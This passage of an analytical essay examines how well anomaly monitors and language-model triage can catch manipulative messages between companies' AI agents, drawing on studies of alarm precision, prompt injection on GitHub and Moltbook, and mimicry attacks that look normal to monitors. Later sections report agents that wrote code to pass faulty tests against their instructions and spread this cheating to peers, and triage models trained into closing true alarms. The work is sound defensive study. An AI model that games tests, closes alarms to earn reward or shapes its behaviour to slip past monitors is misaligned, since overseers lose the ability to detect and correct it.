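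Those tests were about hijacked or rogue agents rather than manipulative messages. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested model judges on chatbot answers with ten kinds of hidden intentions, including false authority and emotional pressure. When GPT-5.4 wasn't told which kind to look for, it missed an average of 27% of the manipulative answers and flagged 10% of the others. With equal numbers of both, 88% of its alarms would be right. If one answer in 100 were manipulative, 7% of its alarms would be right. Srivastav and colleagues made the manipulation overt, so a false but ordinary-looking statement could be harder to catch.

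### How common manipulation is

No one seems to have published a base rate for manipulation in messages between companies' agents. The closest measurements come from public websites where agents read what strangers write, and those measurements differ greatly.

Hidden attacks on AI agents are very rare on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and agents read bug reports that anyone can post. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a search of 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that people can't see on the page but agents can read. The search found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. The count excludes manipulation in visible text, so the total could be much higher.

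Their search also showed the base-rate problem in practice. After several rounds of filtering, 1,019 items still had a language model's "attack" label. Human reviewers checked them all and confirmed only 32 as attacks, a precision of 3%. The 987 false alarms were about seven in a million of the items searched, a lower rate than Axelsson asked for. Precision was still poor because attacks were more than 60 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions. In 101 of the false alarms, a project was using hidden text to coordinate its own agents, and the commands resembled an attack. A company's agents also give each other commands all day, so its monitor could easily make the same mistake.

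On the wider web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight per million. Some were there to protect a site's content or identify bots, so not all would count as manipulation as defined here.

Manipulation appears to be far more common on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by researchers at 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks. The model labeled 12.88% as manipulative and another 1.48% as malicious, which included scams and attempts to steal passwords. The researchers warn that the manipulative category may be too broad. It covered flattery and hostility to humans as well as false authority and demands for obedience, and human reviewers disagreed with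 the model most often on this category.

A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) searched 2.6 million posts for 11 text patterns typical of planted instructions and found them in 0.35%. Such patterns can match harmless discussions of attacks, and they miss manipulation that uses ordinary language. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) attributed 31.9% of the attacks they found on Moltbook to social engineering (deceiving and pressuring the target) and only 3.7% to planted instructions.

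The same hypothetical monitor, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would have a very different precision at each of these base rates:

| What counts as a true case | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack on GitHub | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.003% |
| Manipulative message in the company | 0.002% | 0.18% |
| Planted-instruction pattern on Moltbook | 0.35% | 24% |
| Malicious post on Moltbook | 1.48% | 57% |
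| Manipulative post on Moltbook | 12.88% | 93% |

Axelsson's argument is therefore much weaker where manipulation is common. But a learned baseline may have another problem there. If the company sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary traffic raises an alarm, and 12.88% of that traffic is manipulative, the monitor can catch at most 1/12.88, or about 8%, of the manipulation. This limit applies unless someone first removes the manipulative messages from the sample used to set the threshold. The 93% in the table assumes that this has been done.

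Manipulation also occurs unevenly, which averages don't show. Two accounts on Moltbook, probably run by one person, produced 7,179 of the harmful posts in the 10a Labs data, including 4,999 in one minute. During that minute almost any alarm would have been right, and simply counting posts would have revealed the flood. An estimate of the base rate should therefore count campaigns as well as messages, because one flood can make manipulation look common even when most senders never encounter it.

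A company can use this unevenness by monitoring only the messages where manipulation is most likely. Suppose 100 messages a day announce new bank details, and one is false. The base rate in this group is 1%, so the hypothetical monitor's precision would be 48%. But the monitor would have to distinguish the false notice from 99 honest ones that say nearly the same thing, which makes 90% detection much less plausible.

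### Measuring precision directly

A company that doesn't know the base rate could still estimate its monitor's precision by running the monitor on real traffic and investigating 400 alarms picked at random. It should expect to find fewer than one true alarm if the precision is 0.18%, and 56 if it is 14%. Besides reading the messages, the investigators would have to phone suppliers and check prices, stock and account numbers against independent records.

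Measuring what the monitor misses would be harder. At the company's assumed base rate, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain only two manipulative ones, and finding 100 would take about five million. The company could instead check every message in a few risky groups, such as changes to payment details, and take random samples from the rest. It should also count manipulative messages found through audits and complaints, because counting only those that raised an alarm would make the detection rate look perfect.

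Showing that the false-alarm rate is low enough also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0018%, the company would need about 167,000 independent harmless messages with no false alarms. Investigating 400 alarms would take much less work and could be done first to estimate how often an alarm is right. If all 400 were false, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one alarm in 100 was right.

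## Who reads the alarms and what a false one costs

At five minutes each, the company's 10,000 daily false alarms would take about 833 hours to review, or 104 eight-hour shifts. One reviewer can read 96 alarms in a shift, so the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01% to manage with a single reviewer. An alarm like the bank notice would probably take longer than five minutes, because the reviewer has to reach the supplier by phone.

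Many security teams already have more alarms than they can read. The SANS Institute, in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), calculates that an organization with 4,500 alarms a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. It also cites a survey in which two-thirds of teams couldn't keep up and nearly half of all alarms went uninvestigated. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63% go uninvestigated, based on a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the vendor Vectra AI. Another company sponsored the SANS paper, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Lemon also found that false alarms were the leading operational burden.

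### The people who read them

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers and interviewed 21. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them". Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

Analysts called most of these alarms benign triggers, meaning that the tool correctly matched the pattern it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate reason. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The analysts couldn't turn the alarm off without missing real attacks. Similarly, an honest change of bank would be a benign trigger for a monitor that flags new account numbers.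 People use "false positive" in different senses, which may explain why an earlier study found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem.

People understandably stop trusting alarms like these, because at a precision of 0.18% a reviewer finds one true alarm about every six shifts. Someone who closed every alarm unread would be right 99.8% of the time, and the mistakes would be hard to notice, since a fraudulent payment may go undetected until the real supplier asks for its money.

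Alahmadi and colleagues cite the retailer Target, which lost customers' card data to attackers in 2013. A new detection tool found the attackers' software and raised a high-risk alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centers avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

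Reviewers also make mistakes when they do look. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases from their own security operations center, with about five minutes for each. The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60 decisions. Three of the 12 misjudged a real connection to an attacker's server. In another case, 11 recognized that some developers' traffic was harmless, but only one could say why, and some admitted that it just felt normal. Judging by feel is a poor defense against a false bank notice, because the thief writes it to feel normal. The study covered only one center, and two of its six cases were real attacks, a much higher share than in daily work.

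Having people review more alarms can lower the detection rate. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a simulation in which analysts recognize 90% of real attacks. When they reviewed every alarm instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, and the detection rate fell from 97.1% to 88.5%.

Teams under pressure also silence alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm in particular circumstances. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later, and they lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one covering a type of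 attack.

A company could easily do the same with its agents. If a supplier's new invoicing software set off alarms every day, someone might exempt that supplier, and the exemption could still be in place when a thief took over the supplier's agent.

### Giving the alarms to a language model

A language model could read all 10,000 alarms without fatigue. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Software combined weak signals from many logs into alarms. A model then read each alarm, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background on the people and devices involved. If the model classified the alarm as harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

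The simulation contained 73 attacks, and the software had raised alarms about 39 of them.

| First reader | False alarms a day | Attack alarms closed | Detected attacks lost | Attacks still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | – | – | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 38% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 37% |
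| Gemini 4 with investigation tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 41% |

Without limits or tools, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed a third to a half of the alarms that showed them an attack. Some attacks had caused several alarms and stayed visible through the alarms left open, but 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. Precision rose from 57% to 88%, so a company that checked only the remaining alarms would think the triage had gone well.

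The limits in the third row allowed the model to close an alarm only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alarm's risk score was below 0.9. These limits recovered six of the 17 lost attacks.

The models had relevant evidence but misjudged it. They cited only events that were in the record, and on real attacks more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack. Canale also found that plausible explanations in attacker-controlled text led to more wrong closures. That is worrying for messages between agents, where the sender controls the whole text.

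Results improved greatly when Canale restricted in advance which alarms the model could close. Severe signals and high-risk alarms go straight to analysts, and the model can close only the rest. In three simulations, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those detections depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it lost four attacks.

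This success partly depended on attacks raising more than one alarm. Gemini 4 closed 109 alarms that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alarm that stayed open. The false bank notice is a single message and may raise only one alarm, so closing that alarm by mistake would hide it.

Training can also make a model close alarms too readily. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a true one. Sending a true alarm to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false one earned nothing. If an alarm has probability $p$ of being true, closing it earns an average of $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, while sending it on earns $0.5p$. Closing therefore earns more on average whenever $p < 0.4$, even for an alarm that is 39% likely to be true.

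The model closed 36% of alarms about unfamiliar types of attack before this training and between 43% and 86% afterward, depending on the training run. Canale considers the reward a plausible explanation but couldn't test it directly. At the company, where an alarm has on average a 0.18% chance of being true, these rewards would favor closing almost every alarm.

### More careful investigation

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied why models dismiss true alarms. They gave 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from attacks, to agents running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The agents could search the recorded logs before closing an alarm or passing it to an analyst. They missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alarms, depending on which of five common ways of organizing their reasoning they used.

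The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. In one design, the agent chose each search based on the last result. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alarms when none of its searches returned any records, but 30.3% when at least one did. Asking agents to review their own decisions made those decisions worse overall. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

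Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent can close an alarm only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alarms. It passed 18.4% of all alarms to analysts, and 95% of those were true. At about $0.11 per alarm, it would cost the company around $1,100 a day, far less than the cost of 104 shifts.

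But the alarms were easier to sort than these figures suggest. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alarm from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed five attack alarms and left no false ones, while AIDA missed seven and left about 12. AIDA's result is still impressive because it was not given this pattern, but the test contained few cases where true and false alarms looked alike. Three of AIDA's seven misses were such cases, in which the log lines matched harmless ones except for the time and process number. On a second set with more varied attacks, Tsegai and colleagues report results that work out to 19 of 20 attack alarms caught and two false alarms.

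In another test, *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent also kept nearly all the true alarms (97.1%), but it rejected a smaller share of the false ones (73.4%) than in the earlier test. The paper estimates that human analysts typically keep 85% to 90% of true alarms and reject 70% to 80% of false ones.

Applying each system's rates to the company's daily alarms gives very different results:

| Triage | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision | Shifts of review |
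|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% | 104 |
| Agent in SIR-Bench | 17 | 2,660 | 0.7% | 28 |
| Gemini 4, without limits | 12 | 1,010 | 1.1% | 11 |
| AIDA | 17 | 120 | 13% | 1.4 |

If AIDA's rates carried over to agent messages, triage would make the company's monitor usable. With Gemini 4's rates, the company would still need 11 reviewers and would lose a third of its true alarms. The tests used different alarms, so the table doesn't show that AIDA is the better system.

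### False alarms from agent monitors

Those tests all used alarms from computer systems and networks. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied monitors that read the record of an agent's run. In four combinations of monitor and test set, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. True and false alarms also had similar scores, so raising the threshold couldn't separate them.

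Yan and colleagues built a system that ranks alarms so that people can review the likely false ones first. It learns from 40 runs that people verified as safe and from unlabeled alarms. Of 510 alarms, 239 were false, so a random pick of 27 would contain about 13 false ones. Ranking the alarms by the monitors' own scores put 12 false alarms in the first 27, no better than chance. The new system's first 27 contained about 23 false alarms.

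In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the 5% that the system ranked as most likely false included 94 false alarms, so more than half were true. Closing them automatically would have been a serious mistake, and Yan and colleagues leave every alarm in force until a person has reviewed it. The company has a different problem, because nearly all of its alarms are false and it needs to find the few true ones.

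In LumiMAS, Solomon and colleagues use a language model to remove false alarms. The model reads the log of each suspicious run and assigns it a category, and the alarm is dropped if the category is "benign". This step cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average. A cut of that size would bring the combined detector's average rate from 27% to about 11%, which is still far too high for a company that sees few attacks.

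This classifier tended to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations, probably because both make an agent's output depart from its input. A mislabeled alarm stays open but may go to the wrong person. For example, an engineer might correct a false account number as an ordinary model error and never ask who sent it.

### Choosing a response

Automatic responses are faster than review but make false alarms more harmful. If software cuts off a flagged agent, the agent's current task fails, and so may other tasks that depend on it. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, an agent that sends 300 harmless messages a day has a 95% chance of being cut off at least once that day. BlindGuard's isolation did little harm because several agents were answering the same question, but a company with only one invoice agent has no substitute when that agent is cut off.

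Canale compared automatic containment with human review of every alarm. The automatic version contained 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes. Human review contained 32 but took 28.7 minutes, and it required 76 reviews a day, compared with six for the automatic version. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity. That share would be much higher in a real company, which would face far fewer attacks than the simulation's roughly 49 a day among 200 people.

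The precision a company needs depends on the response. Suppose a response prevents a loss $L$ if the alarm is true and costs $C$ if it is false. It is worth using when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

For a false bank notice that would cost the company $10,000, some plausible figures are:

| Response | Assumed cost of a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the agent | $1,000 | 9% |
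| Block the message | $100 | 1% |
| Delay the payment | $20 | 0.2% |
| Ask the supplier to confirm | $10 | 0.1% |

At a precision of 0.18%, an alarm could justify asking for confirmation but none of the other responses. A monitor with low precision can still be worthwhile if the losses it prevents are large. At $60 an hour, reviewing all 10,000 false alarms would cost about $50,000 a day. The review would pay for itself if the 18 true alarms prevented an average loss of more than about $2,800 each, provided that reviewers recognized the manipulation.

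Waiting gives the company time to collect more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long a defender should wait before acting on an alarm when few users are attackers. In simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting could work well for the bank notice if the next invoice isn't due for weeks, but someone has to use the time to check the account.

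At ten minutes per call, confirming 10,000 messages by phone would take about 1,667 hours a day, and busy employees might start approving requests without checking. Confirming 100 changes of bank details would take only about 17 hours, but the company could then call about every such change, as the telephone rule requires, and wouldn't need the monitor for them.

Ranking alarms for review doesn't require a fixed precision, but the true alarms must be near the top. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Henze (2026) ranked alarms by estimated risk and got an average AUC of 0.92 on eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity. Suppose the scores of true and false alarms follow bell curves of equal width, and reviewers read down the list until they have seen 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. They would find about seven of the 18 true alarms with an AUC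 of 0.92 and about one with an AUC of 0.72.

Learned rankings can also fail badly. In a test described in *CT0* (2026), reviewers could read a quarter of the alarm groups. A learned model put 6.0% of the attack-related groups in that quarter, compared with 42.4% for ranking by number of alarms and about 25% expected from a random order. *CORTEX* (2025) cites more successful systems that learned from analysts' past decisions and reduced the work while missing few attacks. Those systems may also learn the analysts' mistakes, including any habit of closing alarms that seem normal.

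### What would show that triage works

A convincing test would use a company's real messages, with manipulative ones added at a known, low rate and all thresholds fixed in advance. Some attacks should be a single ordinary-looking message, and some should be types the builders hadn't seen. The harmless messages should include honest changes of bank and other things that could set off a false alarm. For comparison, human reviewers and a simple rule should each sort the same alarms.

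The researchers should count the attacks left without an open alarm, as Canale did, and also investigate a random sample of closed alarms. They would need enough attacks to measure how often one is lost this way. Gemini 4 lost none of the first 25 attacks that depended on it, but the true loss rate could still be as high as 11%. About 100 attacks without a loss would lower that upper limit to 3%.

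The company could also base its minimum standard for triage on how many alarms its staff can read. Two reviewers can read 192 alarms a day, so triage would have to close more than 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the 18 true ones. Gemini 4 without limits closed about 90% of the false alarms and missed too many attacks. AIDA closed nearly 99% and kept 97% of the true alarms. The next step would be to test whether it does as well when the true and false alarms are bank notices with the same wording.

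## Whether manipulation looks unusual

If a true bank notice and a false one have the same wording, no analysis of the wording can tell them apart. The problem isn't specific to triage or to language. An anomaly monitor reduces each message to a set of features, such as an embedding, a length or a count of messages per hour, and computes its score from those features alone. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of message $x$ and $s$ for the scoring rule. If $\phi(x) = \phi(y)$, then

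$$s(\phi(x)) = s(\phi(y)),$$

whatever the two messages mean.

Bank notices can meet this condition exactly. The same notice, sent by the same agent at the same time, is true if the supplier opened the account and false if a thief did. Only the bank's records differ, and the monitor doesn't have them, so a better encoder wouldn't help.

This puts a ceiling on the detection rate. Suppose a share $q$ of manipulative messages have features distributed exactly like those of harmless messages. These messages raise alarms at the false-alarm rate $F$, like any harmless message. Even if the monitor catches all the others, its detection rate $D$ can be no higher than

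$$D \le (1 - q) + qF.$$

If half of the manipulative messages look ordinary and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the monitor can catch at most 50.5% of them. To catch 90%, it would have to flag 80% of harmless messages. Nobody seems to have measured what share of manipulative messages between agents look ordinary, though this matters more than most of the figures that monitor builders report.

*What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) describes the same limit for monitors of computer programs. A monitor that observed a running program's entire state, including the contents of its memory, and knew which states were safe would make no mistakes. Real monitors observe only a few features, so they can only distinguish large groups of states, and some groups that look normal also contain harmful states. Security researchers call harmful behavior mimicry when it gives a monitor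 the same readings as normal behavior.

### Monitors of program behavior

Researchers first studied mimicry closely in monitors of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes a monitor that compares short sequences of calls with those recorded during normal operation. It ignores the details of each call, such as which file the program opens. In this respect it resembles an agent monitor that records which agents communicate but not what they write.

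The method worked well at first. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, a retrospective by Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), explains that many attacks force a program to run code it rarely uses, which produces a cluster of unfamiliar sequences of system calls. Normal behavior was also stable. A printing program at MIT produced many new sequences at the start of recording but few later.

In 2001 David Wagner and Drew Dean pointed out that a harmful sequence could look normal to such a monitor, and in 2002 Wagner and Paolo Soto demonstrated one. Other researchers later automated the search for them. By 2008 Forrest and colleagues accepted that an attacker able to corrupt a program's memory could evade almost any system-call monitor that was the only defense.

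Defenders responded by monitoring other features of the calls. One group examined the details of each call instead of the order of calls, and its monitor detected the attack demonstrated in 2002. Another group combined details with order, which improved detection but made the monitor 4 to 10 times slower. A third recorded where in the program each call came from, which improved detection, reduced false alarms and let the monitor learn normal behavior about ten times faster.

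Inoue and Somayaji argue that richer features usually increase false alarms. Each new feature multiplies the number of possible combinations, and a harmless combination that never occurred in training will raise an alarm. For example, 50 senders, 10 types of message and 24 hours of the day give 12,000 combinations. Adding 100 ranges of payment amounts gives 1.2 million, which is more than the number of messages the company has in a day. The third group succeeded by using the place a call comes from, which is closely tied to what the program is doing. This suggests that the choice of features matters more than how many there are.

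Recording more detail makes mimicry harder but does not rule it out. *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models* (2018) describes a monitor that also records branches, the points where a program takes one path or another. In one example, two calls of the same type had identical branches up to the 22nd but differed from the 23rd onward, a difference that the calls alone did not reveal. According to the paper, though, every model of program behavior is open to mimicry in theory.

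Inoue and Somayaji thought researchers were paying too much attention to mimicry. Most of the attacks in the first paper on system-call monitoring exploited programming errors and dangerous, little-used functions, and attackers could reasonably have disguised only one as normal behavior. They blamed the slow adoption of anomaly detection on training requirements and false alarms rather than mimicry. They recommended running several simple monitors, each using a different kind of feature, and combining the results.

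The argument that mimicry is difficult is weaker for messages between agents. To mimic a program's normal behavior, an attacker had to run foreign code inside the program and know precisely what was normal on that computer. Writing an ordinary business message requires neither, and language models write such messages by default.

### Monitors of network payloads

The same thing happened with monitors of payloads, the contents of the packets that computers send over a network. An early monitor, PAYL, learned how often each byte value occurred in a site's normal payloads. Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee then demonstrated a worm whose traffic matched a site's normal statistics. PAYL's developers had expected this kind of attack.

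Those developers, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, built a successor that examines sequences of several bytes. It records every sequence that occurs in normal traffic, and it also has a list of sequences from known attacks. Leaving that list aside, a packet's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of sequences in the packet and $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number that never occurred in training.

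Wang and colleagues tested Anagram on traffic from a university web server and on several real worms and viruses. Using five-byte sequences, it caught every attack while flagging about 0.006% of harmless packets. A version that recorded how often each sequence occurred, rather than only whether it occurred, had to flag 14 times as many harmless packets to catch them all. Anagram also detected the kind of worm that had evaded PAYL. The richer feature was a large improvement, but a false-alarm rate of 0.01% still meant about one alarm an hour on one server.

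Anagram is based on the assumption that a new attack must contain data that the targeted program has never received. This is plausible for an attack on a flaw in software, but a false bank notice works because its contents are familiar. Suppose the notice has 200 characters, including a new 12-digit account number. It contains 196 five-character sequences, and at most 16 of them include a digit of the new number. If everything else is familiar, the score (the share of sequences that are new) is at most 16/196, or about 0.08, and the same notice would get the same score if it were true.

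Agent monitors have taken a similar step from whole messages to smaller units, also with mixed benefits. XG-Guard scores individual words as well as whole responses. When Pan and colleagues removed the word-level scores, AUC fell by 0.09 to 0.11 for prompt attacks on common-sense questions in two agent networks, but by only 0.04 for one set of attacks that planted false records in agents' memory. The monitor already had an AUC of about 0.95 on the planted records without word scores, so there was less room for improvement. The pattern is also consistent with altered instructions leaving telltale phrases more often than false facts do.

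### What metadata and content can reveal

Metadata can expose manipulation that changes who communicates, by what route or how often. If an impostor writes from a new identity, the company can see that this sender has never contacted it. If a document-search agent suddenly messages the payment agent, the route is unusual. If a compromised agent contacts hundreds of others in an hour, its message volume jumps. The monitor can detect all of these changes even if the messages are encrypted.

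Monitoring messages between programs is much older than language-model agents. Forrest and colleagues cite a 1999 system that learned the normal sequence of messages in an application made of many communicating programs and could distinguish normal operation from rogue clients. But those programs used a fixed message format, so the sequence contained much more of the information than it does when agents write freely.

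A monitor that checks only metadata can't detect a lie that a known sender tells over the usual route at an ordinary time. A monitor that also reads content can look for a command hidden in a document, a threat, or a claim that contradicts an earlier message, but it can't determine from the content alone whether a new claim is true.

| Manipulation | Possible sign in metadata | Possible sign in content |
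|---|---|---|
| Notice from an impostor | New sender | None, if the wording is ordinary |
| Hidden instructions in a document | None until the agent acts on them | Commands where there should be information |
| Flood of false requests | Burst of messages | Repetition |
| False bank notice from the supplier's agent | None | New account number, as in a true notice |

*Detecting and Analyzing Agent Communication Anomalies in Distributed Energy System Control*, by Frost, Heiken and colleagues, compares the two kinds of information directly. Its agents are conventional programs that follow a set protocol, not language models. They manage batteries and ask each other for power when they predict a shortage or surplus. The researchers manipulated one agent so that it regularly asked for help it didn't need. The other agents treated these requests as real and reserved power, which could leave them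 short and cause them to start their own negotiations. When the false requests came every minute, more than half of all messages in the system would not have been sent without them.

Frost and colleagues tested four anomaly detectors, first with only the sender and time of each message and then with its contents, such as the type of request and the amount of power. The detectors that covered the whole system did best with only the sender and time. The best of them had an F1 of 0.93 when false requests came every 15 minutes, but only 0.50 when they came every minute, because negotiations were frequent in the system anyway.

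Detectors that covered only the manipulated agent had the opposite problem. Their best F1 was 0.89 when requests came every minute, which was unusual for that agent, but about 0.6 when they came every 15 minutes. Reading the contents helped one of these detectors greatly and two slightly, but not the fourth.

In each false request, the agent lied by claiming a need it didn't have. The detectors found these lies through their timing, so the experiment shows that metadata can reveal a regular stream of lies but gives no reason to think the detectors would catch a single one. Detection also depended heavily on the comparison group, because the same behavior was ordinary for the system but unusual for the agent.

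Neither this experiment nor the tests of LumiMAS's metadata and text detectors included a routine message with a single false statement. Both kinds of detector should do worst on such messages.

### When bad behavior becomes normal

An anomaly-based monitor can also fail because other agents start misbehaving in the same way, so the behavior no longer looks unusual. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to work around the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

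Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents running on the same model in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, labeled accepted or rejected depending on whether it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a further experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Nothing in these networks carried an accepted label. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

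This isn't manipulation as defined here, because the cheating agents didn't need to persuade anyone. In one experiment, about as many agents cheated when the cheater sent a chat message recommending the cheat (53 of 84) as when it didn't (54 of 84). A monitor checking messages for pressure or deception would therefore have found nothing, even though the agents were leading one another to break their instructions.

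A monitor that compares agents with their peers has a worse problem. BlindGuard's anomaly score, for example, is the negative of an agent's average similarity to the group. Suppose a team has ten agents, and the cosine similarity is 0.9 between two submissions of the same kind, 0.3 between an honest submission and a cheating one, and 1 between an agent's submission and itself.

| Cheating agents | Score of a cheating agent | Score of an honest agent |
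|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −0.73 |
| 5 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 7 | −0.73 | −0.49 |
| 9 | −0.85 | −0.37 |

A higher score means an agent is more anomalous. A lone cheater scores clearly higher than the honest agents, but when half the team cheats, both groups score the same. When more than half cheat, the monitor ranks honest agents as the most suspicious, and cutting off the top-scoring agents removes the ones most likely to report the problem.

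Vaid did not test such a monitor, and the cosines in the example are invented. Every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote original code, so real cheats might resemble each other less than they do in the example. In the large networks, cheaters remained a minority, at about 23% of the 256 agents after three rounds. A monitor that compared each agent with the whole network might still have worked there, but one that compared each agent only with its neighbors could have failed wherever cheaters were concentrated.

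The spread also had limits. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see an accepted cheat. In a team where everyone else cheated, an agent like this would be the anomaly. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%.

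All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident outside the laboratory in which undesired behavior seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, and there is no evidence that any of them tried to report it. But the agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much the others influenced them.

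A monitor that compares agents with earlier, clean runs, as LumiMAS does, would keep flagging cheats however many agents cheated, provided that cheating changed the features it measures and nobody retrained it on the new behavior. A fixed rule also works however many agents cheat, because it doesn't compare them with each other. To count cheats, Vaid used software that applied such a rule to each submission's code and test results. At first 78% of its flags were right, and after a revision at least 99.4% were right in the next six experiments. Cheating was common in these experiments, which makes high precision easier to reach.

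Detecting cheating may not be enough to stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A monitor might therefore have to withhold a flagged message from other agents rather than deliver it with a warning. Vaid suggests testing whether removal works.

### What looking normal costs an attacker

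Defenders of anomaly monitoring can reply that a monitor may be useful even if it never catches a careful attacker. Having to stay within normal behavior to avoid an alarm may limit the harm the attacker can do.

The history of system-call monitors gives this reply some support. The attack in the 2002 demonstration had to be 17 times as long as the original to look normal, which would make it impractical for exploiting some flaws. It also had to fit the target's own baseline. Only 29% of the sequences in the printing program's profile at MIT also appeared in its profile at the University of New Mexico, so an attack designed for one site might have stood out at the other. But Forrest and colleagues note that nobody had thoroughly tested how much protection these differences gave.

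Limits on speed work in a similar way. A Linux extension from the same research group delayed isolated unusual calls imperceptibly, but delayed clusters exponentially longer, often by hours or days in a real attack. An alarm on the hourly message count could similarly slow an agent. If sending more than 140 messages an hour raises an alarm, a sender needs at least 71 hours to send 10,000 messages without raising one, which gives people time to notice the campaign in other ways.

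Staying hidden can defeat an attacker's purpose. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) examined attacks that change the timing of traffic signals. Small changes took longer to detect than large ones but blocked fewer vehicles in total before detection. The paper concludes that the detector can make stealthy attacks "essentially pointless in this example".

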